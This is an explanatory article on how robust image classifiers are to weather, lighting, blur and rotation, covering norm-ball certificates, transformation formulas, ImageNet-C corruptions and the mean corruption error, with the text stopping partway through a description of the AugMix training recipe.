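# Robustness of image classifiers to weather, lighting, scratches and other natural image changes

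## Small pixel changes, natural changes and what a guarantee means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which training adjusts to fit labelled examples. A classifier is robust to a change in the picture if the label stays the same. Robustness matters wherever a camera works unattended, because the camera may photograph the same object in bright sun, at dusk, through fog or through a scratched cover.

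Researchers have studied two kinds of image change, mostly separately. Adversarial robustness concerns small changes to pixel values chosen to cause an error. Corruption robustness concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain, snow and shifts in brightness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, analysed more than 400 papers and found the same split in the tools, with mathematical verification used for adversarial changes and testing on altered images used for corruptions. Whether the proofs used for adversarial changes can also cover weather, lighting and damage is a separate question, which requires some definitions to state.

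### Pictures as arrays, classifiers as functions

A computer represents a picture as an array of numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of MNIST, a standard practice dataset of handwritten digits. Each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, ranging from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Photographs from ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classification, usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Image files commonly store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale.

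The classifier takes this array, computes a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. Albarghouthi considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic because nobody can write down a formula for "contains a cat". However, one can write down a weaker requirement: given a picture with a known label, the classifier must assign that label to every picture in a specified set around it. What this requirement guarantees depends largely on the choice of set.

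The usual choice is based on a distance between arrays. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single number. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one number in a picture changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest don't change, the L-infinity distance is 0.4 and the L2 distance is 0.5. A norm ball is the set of all pictures x within a fixed distance ε, the radius, of a given picture x₀, written ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. For a picture of only two numbers, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square.

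### Why research settled on norm balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the focus on small pixel changes to a discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group found that a small change to the pixel values of a correctly labelled picture, typically too small for a person to notice, could make a leading classifier return a different label. Most of the literature uses the term "adversarial example" for a picture that lies inside a norm ball around a correctly classified original and gets a wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a wider meaning: any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with or without an original. The weakness is severe even under the narrow meaning. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that modern classifiers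 often have close to 0% accuracy against L2 changes of size 0.5.

Norm balls are practical because one distance and one number define the whole problem, so groups can compare results. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules. A small enough ball also plausibly preserves the label, since a picture of a zebra still shows a zebra after a change too small for a person to see. Balls are also convenient for proofs. An L-infinity ball is a box in which each number has its own lower and upper limit, and a verifier can carry these limits through a network layer by layer. An L2 ball works well with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For example, if a two-label classifier decides by the sign of a score, and the score is 0.6 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then no picture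 closer than 0.3 can get the other label.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the rules matched any real threat. They could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needs a change to be indistinguishable, and they observed that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also objected that distance in pixel values is a poor measure of the differences people see, which bears more directly on weather and lighting.

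### Why a slightly brighter picture lies outside the ball

A semantic transformation is a change to an image, such as darkening, fog or rotation, that alters many pixels but leaves the correct label the same. It has one or more parameters, such as the density of the fog or the angle of the rotation. The transformation set of an image contains every version of it that those parameters can produce within a stated range. That range needs to be chosen carefully. For example, *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of haze that, at full strength, turns the whole image into a single flat colour, so no label can be correct.

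Now take a 224 by 224 colour picture and add 0.1 to every number in it. A person sees the same scene, slightly brighter. The L2 distance between the two pictures is

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 0.1 × 388 = 38.8.

(Numbers already above 0.9 stop at 1, so the true figure is somewhat lower for a picture with very bright areas.)

A certificate is a proof, or a guarantee with a stated probability of error, that the predicted label stays the same over a whole set of images. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for L2 balls. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture, while Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change. Carlini and colleagues used smoothing, as did Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour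 and colleagues (2025) in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. For comparison, the table gives the share of ImageNet test pictures that each group classified correctly and certified, using the best setting at each radius. The second column converts the radius into the uniform brightening that fits inside it.

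| L2 radius | Brightening that fits, in steps of 1/255 | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (36/255) | 0.09 | – | – | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 71.1% | 74% | – |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 54.3% | 64% | 22.4% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 29.5% | 40% | – |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 13.1% | 29% | – |

The brighter picture is at a distance of 38.8, about thirteen times the largest radius in the table. Most pictures have a certificate at radius 0.5, but that radius allows a uniform brightening of only a third of one step, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. The classifier may well label the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate does not cover it. *RRISE* (2026) points out that a certificate of this kind holds for any change inside the radius, whatever its source, so it would cover a patch of mist within the radius just as it covers an attack,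 although visible mist is too large a change to qualify.

The L2 distance is so large because the square root in the calculation grows with the number of pixels. The same brightening of a CIFAR-10 picture covers an L2 distance of only 5.5, although it looks the same to a person. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) used the same factor to convert between distances in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. On CIFAR-10, every change of at most 2/255 per number lies within an L2 distance of 2 × √3,072 / 255 ≈ 0.435. Uniform brightening is the extreme case because it moves every number by the full amount allowed.

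Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. Turning a square of 22 by 22 pixels from black to white, about 1% of the picture, also produces a change with an L2 length of roughly 38, and if the square covers the only object in view, the correct label may change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that pictures at the same distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously different.

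The brightened image is closer to the original in L-infinity distance, at just 0.1. That is still 25.5 steps of 1/255, while Salman and colleagues reported certified results for 2 steps on CIFAR-10 and one step on ImageNet. A box of radius 0.1 would also contain far more than brighter and darker versions of the picture. Albarghouthi uses such a box around an MNIST digit to express the requirement "stay correct under a change of brightness", but the box lets all 784 pixel values change independently, whereas a uniform brightness change has only one parameter.

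Even the L-infinity distance is a poor measure of how noticeable a movement is. If a black area meets a white one along a vertical edge 224 pixels high, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes 672 color values along the edge from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is then 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is about 26, although hardly anyone would notice the shift.

A classifier with a larger safe radius in pixel distance does not necessarily withstand more haze. Paterson and colleagues compared two small networks trained on German speed-limit signs. For each of 30 pictures, they computed the smallest L-infinity change and the lightest haze, on a scale from 0 to 1, that produced an error. For one sign, the first network failed at an L-infinity change of 0.002 and the second only at 0.006, yet the first withstood haze up to 0.623 and the second only up to 0.525. For another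 sign, both networks failed at 0.002, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other. An experiment with two small networks and one type of sign cannot show how common such reversals are.

### Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and certificates

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 test photographs and wants to know how well its classifier handles darkening of up to 40%. It could measure how often the classifier labels the photographs correctly at a typical level of darkening. It could also count the photographs that the classifier labels correctly at every level in the range, or only those for which there is a proof that it does so. Reports of "robustness" may mean any of these three measures, and the results can differ widely.

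Benchmarks usually measure average accuracy by applying corruptions (fixed or random degradations such as snow or blur) to the test images and counting correct labels. Average accuracy can be high even when worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every transformation in the set, is zero. For example, if every photograph is misclassified over some band covering 5% of the darkening range, and the bands differ between photographs, average accuracy over the range is 95%, but no photograph is classified correctly at every darkening level.

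Worst-case accuracy is hard to compute, so researchers search for failures instead. Any failure they find is conclusive, but they may miss others, so the accuracy they report is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Poor searches have misled people repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues cite three re-evaluations which together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Even when a transformation has a single parameter and one can try many levels in turn, testing can miss failures between those levels. Paterson and colleagues warn that a correct label at one level of haze does not guarantee correct labels at lighter levels. On their 30 signs, testing and formal verification put the first failure at the same level each time, but they did not claim that this would hold for the rest of the data.

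*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and verification as estimating the same quantity from opposite sides, with attacks giving an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and verification a lower bound. If a search finds a harmful level of darkening for 300 of the laboratory's 1,000 photographs, including those misclassified before any darkening, worst-case accuracy is at most 70%. If a verifier certifies 550 correctly classified photographs, worst-case accuracy is at least 55%. The remaining 150 are undecided. Either a harmful level exists and the search missed it, or none exists and the proof method was too weak to show this.

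The 55% in this example is the certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are both classified correctly and covered by a certificate. Both conditions are necessary. A program that answers "zebra" to everything never changes its label, so every picture could have a certificate. But on a test with 1,000 equally common categories, its certified accuracy would be 0.1%. Each certificate applies to one test picture and the set around it. For future pictures, certified accuracy is a statistical estimate, subject to sampling error. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 100 ImageNet pictures and Carlini and colleagues 1,000, so the three-point difference between their results at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The sixteen-point difference at radius 3.0 is much harder to explain by chance.

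### Soundness and the chance of error

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an image for which the set contains a label-changing transformation. A sound method may still refuse to certify a safe image. Li and colleagues call a method complete if it refuses only when such a transformation exists. They explain that complete verification is NP-complete, with running times that can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so most methods for large networks are incomplete in order to run faster. A method that is sound in theory can also be unsound in software, because computers round numbers. Li and colleagues report two studies in which rounding made supposedly complete verifiers unsound, in ways that someone could exploit to obtain a false certificate.

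A deterministic guarantee has no built-in chance of error, while a probabilistic one allows a small chance, often 0.1%, because the method estimates the classifier's behavior from random samples. A probabilistic certificate still covers every image in the set, such as every fog density in a range, rather than 99.9% of them. The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample led the method to issue a certificate it should have withheld, so over 1,000 pictures one would expect at most about one such mistake.

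Hu and colleagues argue that even this rules out probabilistic certificates where security is critical. A user can lower the error rate by drawing more samples, but sampling already takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures, at up to 100,000 samples each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Deterministic certificates avoid this sampling but so far cover fewer pictures. At an L2 radius of 1, the network of Hu and colleagues reaches 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 64% for the sampling method of Hedayatnia and colleagues.

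## Writing light, haze, blur and rotation as formulas

The usual way to specify a transformation set is to write a function g(x, a), which takes a picture x and a parameter a and returns the changed picture, and to choose a range R of allowed values for a. The set is then

{ g(x, a) : a in R }.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) define the set this way in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. They note that a norm ball is the special case in which *a* has a separate parameter for every pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A rotation has one parameter, a combined change of brightness and contrast has two, and a square patch that hides part of the picture has three (two for its position and one for its size).

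Some transformation sets are finite. A picture can shift by only a limited number of whole pixels, so Mohapatra and colleagues tried every shift and every patch, which took less than 1.5 seconds on their small pictures. But a rotation angle can take infinitely many values, so no test can try them all.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) sorts twelve common transformations into three groups. A point transformation computes each new pixel from the old pixel in the same place, a convolution also uses the neighbouring pixels, and a geometric transformation moves pixels.

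### Brightness, contrast and gamma

For brightness and contrast, which are point transformations, Mohapatra and colleagues use

x′ = min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1).

The parameter b adds the same amount to every pixel value, much as stray light does when it falls evenly on a sensor. The factor 1 + c multiplies every value, roughly as a longer or shorter exposure does, which widens or narrows the gap between light and dark pixels. The min and max clip the results, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

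Other groups use terms such as "contrast" for different sets of image changes. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use e^k·(x + b), which adds before it multiplies and does not clip the result. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied an Airbus prototype and scaled contrast around a mean pixel value of 0.2585. If contrast rises by 50%, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.9 under the TSS formula with b = 0, but 0.2585 + 1.5 × 0.3415 ≈ 0.77 under the Airbus one. A range such as "±10% contrast" is therefore ambiguous unless the formula is given.

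Clipping destroys information. If b is 0.3, pixels of 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, and darkening the picture by 0.3 afterwards turns both into 0.7. Without clipping they would become 1.1 and 1.2, which an ordinary image file cannot hold. Elboher and colleagues verified brightness changes of up to 0.5 with no clipping in the formula. When a change pushes any pixel outside the range 0 to 1, such a proof covers the unclipped image instead of the clipped one that a camera would record.

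Their main finding, from the 1,145 test pictures that the classifier correctly labelled as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these, was that it was considerably more vulnerable to noise (an L-infinity ball) than to brightness or contrast changes. Only the size of this gap is informative, because the definitions rule out the opposite result at equal settings. A ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1. It also contains every contrast change of up to 10%, because such a change moves no pixel by more than 0.1 × (1 − 0.2585) ≈ 0.074.

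Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power:

x′ = x^γ.

Cameras and screens use power curves like this to convert between light and stored numbers. Black and white stay fixed, so no values need clipping. A mid-grey of 0.5 falls to 0.25 at γ = 2 and rises to 0.71 at γ = 0.5. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, note that the effect looks like a change of brightness. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their parameters, so γ = 2 followed by γ = 0.5 should restore the original.

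Gamma correction can permanently lose detail in an image file with 256 brightness levels. At γ = 2, the twelve darkest levels all round to 0, and no later correction can separate them. On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko estimated that for γ between 0.86 and 1.15, this rounding error stays below an L2 length of 0.18 in nine cases out of ten. Certified accuracy dropped significantly when they accounted for the error.

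### Blur and rotation

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A neighbour k rows and l columns away gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(k² + l²) / (2α)),

and the weights add up to 1. The parameter α is the square of the blur's radius. At a radius of one pixel, a single white pixel on a black background drops to about 0.16 and its light spreads to the pixels around it. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues use the fact that two blurs in a row add their α values, so radii of 3 and 4 pixels combine to one of 5. Physically, blur of this kind stands for poor focus, or for grease or water on the lens.

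Blur from a real lens may need a more complex formula. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, starts from the sensor manufacturer's four-parameter blur model. Current verifiers could not handle the model's mathematical operations, so the team trained a small neural network to approximate it and verified that network together with the detector. They judged the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The proof covers the approximation, so it applies to the manufacturer's formula only as far as that judgement holds.

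Rotation is a geometric transformation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, whose intended use is runway detection during landing, compute it backwards. For each position (i, j) in the new picture, measured from the centre, they find the point in the old picture that it came from:

i₀ = i·cos θ + j·sin θ, j₀ = −i·sin θ + j·cos θ.

This point usually falls between pixels. Interpolation means computing a value for it from the pixels nearby, and the common bilinear method uses the four nearest, each with the weight

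max(0, 1 − |i₀ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |j₀ − l|)

for the pixel in row k and column l. If the point lies 0.3 of the way from one row to the next and 0.6 of the way from one column to the next, the four weights are 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18.

The angle θ describes a camera that rolls around its line of sight, as on a banking aircraft, not one that moves sideways and sees another face of the object. The formula also needs a rule for filling the corners, where the rotated picture has no pixels from the original. Mohapatra and colleagues extend the edge of the picture outwards and interpolate with slightly different weights, so their picture at 10° differs slightly from the one Cohen and colleagues would compute. Because each rotation interpolates afresh, two rotations of 15° also give a slightly different picture from one of 30°. For this reason, *TSS* treats rotation separately from blur and brightness.

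### Haze as a mixture of scene and airlight

Droplets or particles in the air weaken the light that travels from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, and this added light is called airlight. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard optical model of both effects, which in this notation is

x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·A, with t = exp(−β·d).

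Here A is the colour of the airlight, d is the distance from the camera to the object the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so β is at least about 0.003 per metre.

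If everything in the picture is equally far away, t is a single number, and haze is the brightness and contrast formula with c = t − 1 and b = (1 − t)·A. With t = 0.8 and white airlight (A = 1), each pixel x becomes 0.8x + 0.2. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.36 and 0.84, so both get lighter and the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48. *Haze Density Estimation via Modeling of Scattering Coefficients of Iso-depth Regions* (2018) likewise describes hazy photographs as low in contrast and slightly over-exposed. At a visibility of 1 km, t falls to 0.8 at about 75 metres.

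Most outdoor scenes contain objects at many distances. The table shows how a dark pixel and a light one change at a visibility of 1 km with white airlight.

| Distance | t | 0.2 becomes | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 100 m | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 500 m | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The same original value of 0.2 becomes three different values. No single brightness and contrast setting or gamma curve can do that, because these transformations always map equal inputs to equal outputs. The dark object at 500 metres ends up lighter than the light object at 10 metres.

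Simulating realistic haze requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances from pairs of photographs taken side by side, then had to repair large holes and errors in the estimates. They produced 20,550 foggy street scenes this way, but only 550 were carefully refined and came with detailed labels.

*DehazeNeRF* (2023) derives the haze model from a fuller account of light transport by assuming that light scatters only once on its way to the camera, that the air neither emits nor absorbs light, and that the haze is uniform. *UniSER* (2025) instead lets haze density fall with height. It also uses β = 3.912/visibility, which defines visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 2% instead of 5%. A visibility of 1 km therefore means fog about 30% denser under the 2% definition than under the 5% one.

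Even in a laboratory, the parameters are hard to estimate. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) used pictures taken through a chamber with a fixed fog path of 114 mm, which is close to the equal-distance case. It used the formula only as a physical motivation for its simulated fog and did not estimate β, because the display, the camera and the brightness of the fog were not calibrated.

### Comparing classifiers under haze, contrast and blur

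Paterson and colleagues built DeepCert to compare classifiers under changes that matter where the classifier will work. Their haze formula is

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C,

where C is the haze colour and ε runs from 0 to 1. This is the optical model at a single distance, with t = 1 − ε. That simplification suits a tightly cropped traffic sign, which is flat and all at one distance, better than it suits a street. Their contrast formula is

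x′ = min(max((x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), 0), 1),

which pushes values away from mid-grey. Apart from the clipping, it exactly undoes haze of colour 0.5. At ε = 0.5, everything below 0.25 turns black and everything above 0.75 turns white. Blur is Gaussian, with ε proportional to its radius.

DeepCert's evaluation used six networks trained on seven kinds of German speed-limit sign, two at each of three levels of complexity. For each test picture, DeepCert searched for the lowest strength of the image change at which the network gave a wrong label. The two most complex networks were almost equally accurate on clear pictures, at 98.8% and 98.4%. The first was more accurate in haze until ε reached about 0.7, but the second was more accurate beyond that point and under contrast changes. One of the mid-sized networks withstood haze relatively well but contrast changes poorly. On CIFAR-10, the most complex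 networks were about 85% accurate on clear pictures, against roughly 50% for the simpler ones, but were less accurate than the simpler ones once blur passed 0.7.

These results show that accuracy on clear pictures can be a poor guide to which classifier to install, and that testing only one kind of change isn't enough to choose one either. They come from small networks and 32 by 32 pictures, with two networks per level, so they don't establish which designs cope best with haze in general. The crossovers also occur at high values of ε, and whether they matter depends on how often such dense haze occurs at the site and whether a person could still read the sign in it.

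Testing can miss the lowest haze level at which a classifier fails. A small network first mislabelled a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck as an automobile at a haze level of 0.0723, labelled it correctly again at 0.18, and labelled it a bird at 0.365. Formal verification found the first error, but DeepCert's tests reported only the one at 0.365. The tests repeatedly halve the interval between a level known to give a correct label and a level known to give a wrong one. Once they find an error at 0.5 and a correct label at 0.25, they never check below 0.25 again.

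### Who sets the range, and when the label stops being true

In most work on verification, the researchers choose the range, so the results depend on that choice as much as on the classifier. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) combines rotations of ±2° with ±10% contrast and ±1% brightness, following earlier work, and elsewhere uses rotations of ±40°. The researchers split the wider range into 200 parts and proved 82.1% of the parts safe, but only 15% of the handwritten digits were proved safe over the whole range, because that requires a proof for every part. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues allow brightness to vary by ±40%, and random changes within that range cut a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

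*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) set the range of alterations by testing people. About 2,000 participants saw altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The researchers measured each alteration by its estimated visible effect, from 0 for none to 1 for total loss, because the same parameter value can have opposite effects on different pictures. For example, brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark picture but hides them in a bright one. They then found the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For ImageNet pictures, this was 0.87 for brightness, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61.

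This choice is better founded than a round number, but it has limitations. Telling cars from everything else is easier than telling apart a thousand categories. A drop in average accuracy is also weak evidence about any single picture, and a certificate applies to a single picture. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 14 kinds of change, 16 categories and 7,718 participants. Its measure of visible effect does not apply to rotation, so it gives no limit for angles.

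How far a picture can be rotated without changing its label depends on what it shows. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019) observe in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* that rotation is generally safe for telling cats from dogs, but not for telling a 6 from a 9. They add that every image operation changes the label if it is strong enough. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a program that learned a single rotation range of about ±120° for all digits, although the 6s in its training data had been rotated far less.

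Even a separate range of rotations for each label may be too coarse. In *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022), a classifier must label cartoon figures as upright or upside down when they are already tilted by up to 45°. A figure that leans 40° to the left can turn only another 50° to the left before it lies on its side, but it can turn 130° to the right.

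If the certified range includes changes that make the label false, the certificate proves that the classifier makes an error. A classifier proven to answer "6" at every angle must misread an upside-down 6, which anyone would call a 9. Fog can cause the same problem by hiding the object. Beyond about 1.85 times the visibility, a black stroke and its white background differ by less than one brightness step (1/255), so the image no longer shows what the sign says. Paterson and colleagues found, for example, that 50 km/h signs seemed almost immune to haze, but only because both of the most complex networks answered "50 km/h" to a blank image.

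### What one formula leaves out

A certificate for one formula covers another kind of change only if the certified set includes every image that change can produce. For example, a certificate for every contrast cut of up to 20% combined with every brightness rise of up to 0.2 also covers white haze at a single distance down to t = 0.8, because each such haze is one of those combinations. It does not cover the street scene with objects at 10 and 500 metres, or a picture tilted by 2°.

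Combinations of changes need formulas too, since dusk and a dirty lens can occur together. Elboher and colleagues could verify noise and brightness together because both only add to the pixel values. They had no immediate way to verify noise and contrast together, because the verifier would have to multiply two unknown quantities.

To choose which changes to test, Hu and colleagues consulted an engineering checklist of hazards for computer vision and found 954 entries that concern the image itself. Two widely used software libraries offered 50 transformations between them. Of these, 31 matched a hazard and could vary continuously, and the experiment with human participants covered eight. Rendered snow and frost, scratches drawn as curves, and changes that nobody can write as a formula must be defined in other ways.

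## What corruption benchmarks have found

Snow, frost and patchy fog have no short formula, but a program can draw them onto a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used such programs to build ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of corruption robustness. It estimates average accuracy,

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

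where f is the classifier, x a test picture, y its correct label and c a corruption. P is the share of pictures that get the correct label under one corruption, and E_c is the average of that share over all the corruptions. The programs draw their snow and fog at random, without searching for the snowfall that would do a given classifier the most harm.

### How ImageNet-C draws snow, frost and fog

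The benchmark has fifteen corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The benchmark applies fifteen corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This produces 75 altered copies of each image, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how well a classifier handles changes it was not trained on.

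The code is public. The software library YAMLE includes a version adapted to several image sizes, and the settings below are the ones it lists for full-size images.

For fog, the program first draws a cloudy pattern F with values from 0 to 1. It starts with a coarse grid, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller random amounts. It then computes

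x′ = (x + k·F) · M / (M + k),

where M is the highest value in the picture and k rises from 1.5 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. If M is 1, level 1 gives x′ = 0.4x + 0.6F and level 5 gives x′ = 0.25x + 0.75F. This is the haze formula with a transmission of 0.4 to 0.25, except that the airlight varies at random across the picture and distance plays no part. At level 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.8 where the pattern is brightest and 0.2 where it is darkest, whereas white haze would turn it into 0.8 everywhere. Even level 1 is dense. At a visibility of 1 km, an object has to be about 300 metres away before transmission falls to 0.4. Levels 3 and 4 have the same density and differ only in how ragged the pattern is.

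To simulate frost, the program picks one of a handful of ready-made frost images, cuts out a random piece and adds it to the photograph. At level 1, it leaves the photograph at full brightness and adds the frost at 40% of its brightness. At level 5, it dims the photograph to 60% and adds the frost at 75%.

To simulate snow, the program fills a blank layer with random values, enlarges it so that single points become flakes, and removes everything below a threshold. It blurs the remaining flakes in a random downward direction. It then blends the photograph with a whitened grey copy and adds the flakes, along with a second set of the same flakes turned upside down.

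The brightness corruption only brightens images, adding between 0.1 and 0.5 to the brightness of each pixel, so none of the fifteen corruptions darkens a picture the way dusk does. Low light is represented only through its side effects, such as Gaussian noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich include partly because it occurs in dim conditions. The contrast corruption, which they classify as "digital" although contrast also depends on lighting, only reduces contrast, to between 40% and 5% of its original value.

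### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen results. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

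Suppose a classifier mislabels 40%, 48%, 54%, 60% and 68% of pictures at the five levels of fog. These rates add up to 270. AlexNet's average error in fog is 81.9%, so its five rates add up to 409.5, and the classifier's corruption error for fog is 270 / 409.5 = 65.9%. If the classifier's rates for brightness are 26%, 28%, 30%, 34% and 40%, they add up to 158. AlexNet's add up to 282.5, so the corruption error for brightness is 55.9%. With only these two corruptions, the mCE would be the average of the two corruption errors, 60.9%.

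This score partly depends on accuracy on clear pictures, because a classifier that is better on them usually makes fewer errors in fog as well. The relative corruption error first subtracts each classifier's error on clear pictures. If the example classifier mislabels 24% of clear pictures, fog adds 54 − 24 = 30 points to its average error. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clear pictures, so fog adds 38.4 points to its error, and the relative corruption error is 30 / 38.4 = 78%. The same calculation for brightness gives 7.6 / 13 = 58%.

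Either version can mislead when read alone. A classifier that labels every image "zebra" would have a perfect relative error of 0%. The mCE also weights every corruption equally, however often it occurs in practice. Three of the fifteen corruptions are snow, frost and fog, while seven are types of noise or blur, so a method can improve its mCE considerably without helping in bad weather.

### The results in 2019

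Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers still use as a reference, the error on clear pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%. But the relative score rose slightly, to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better network designs had barely changed robustness itself, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from higher overall accuracy.

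The table breaks this down. ResNet-50's error rates follow from multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's average error rates.

| Pictures | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 43.5% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Snow | 86.7% | 68% | 78% | 101% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% | 62% |
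| Noise (average of three) | 90.1% | 74% | 82% | 106% |
| Blur (average of four) | 80.8% | 65% | 81% | 110% |
| Digital (average of four) | 70.6% | 54% | 78% | 120% |

The overall result does not show the differences between kinds of weather. Fog and extra brightness reduced ResNet-50's accuracy clearly less than AlexNet's, while snow and frost reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount. Noise and blur reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 still mislabelled more than half of the foggy pictures and two thirds of the snowy ones.

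Some networks of the time did better than ResNet-50 on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%. ResNet-50 did worse when Hendrycks and Dietterich first ran a standard noise-removal filter over every picture. Its mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a classifier's label stays the same as an image changes gradually over about thirty frames. ResNet-50's label changed between neighbouring frames about 3% of the time as brightness shifted and 7.5% of the time as snow moved. At the 3% rate, the label changes almost once per sequence on average.

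### Higher scores through altered training pictures

Earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training a network on pictures with one type of blur does not teach it to handle other types. So researchers turned to data augmentation with a wider mix of changes, in which the training program randomly alters each picture before the network processes it.

The best-known recipe is that of Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. For each training picture x, the program builds three altered versions. Each goes through a chain of one to three random operations, such as a small rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colours. The program averages the three with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 1, and blends the result with the original:

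x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃),

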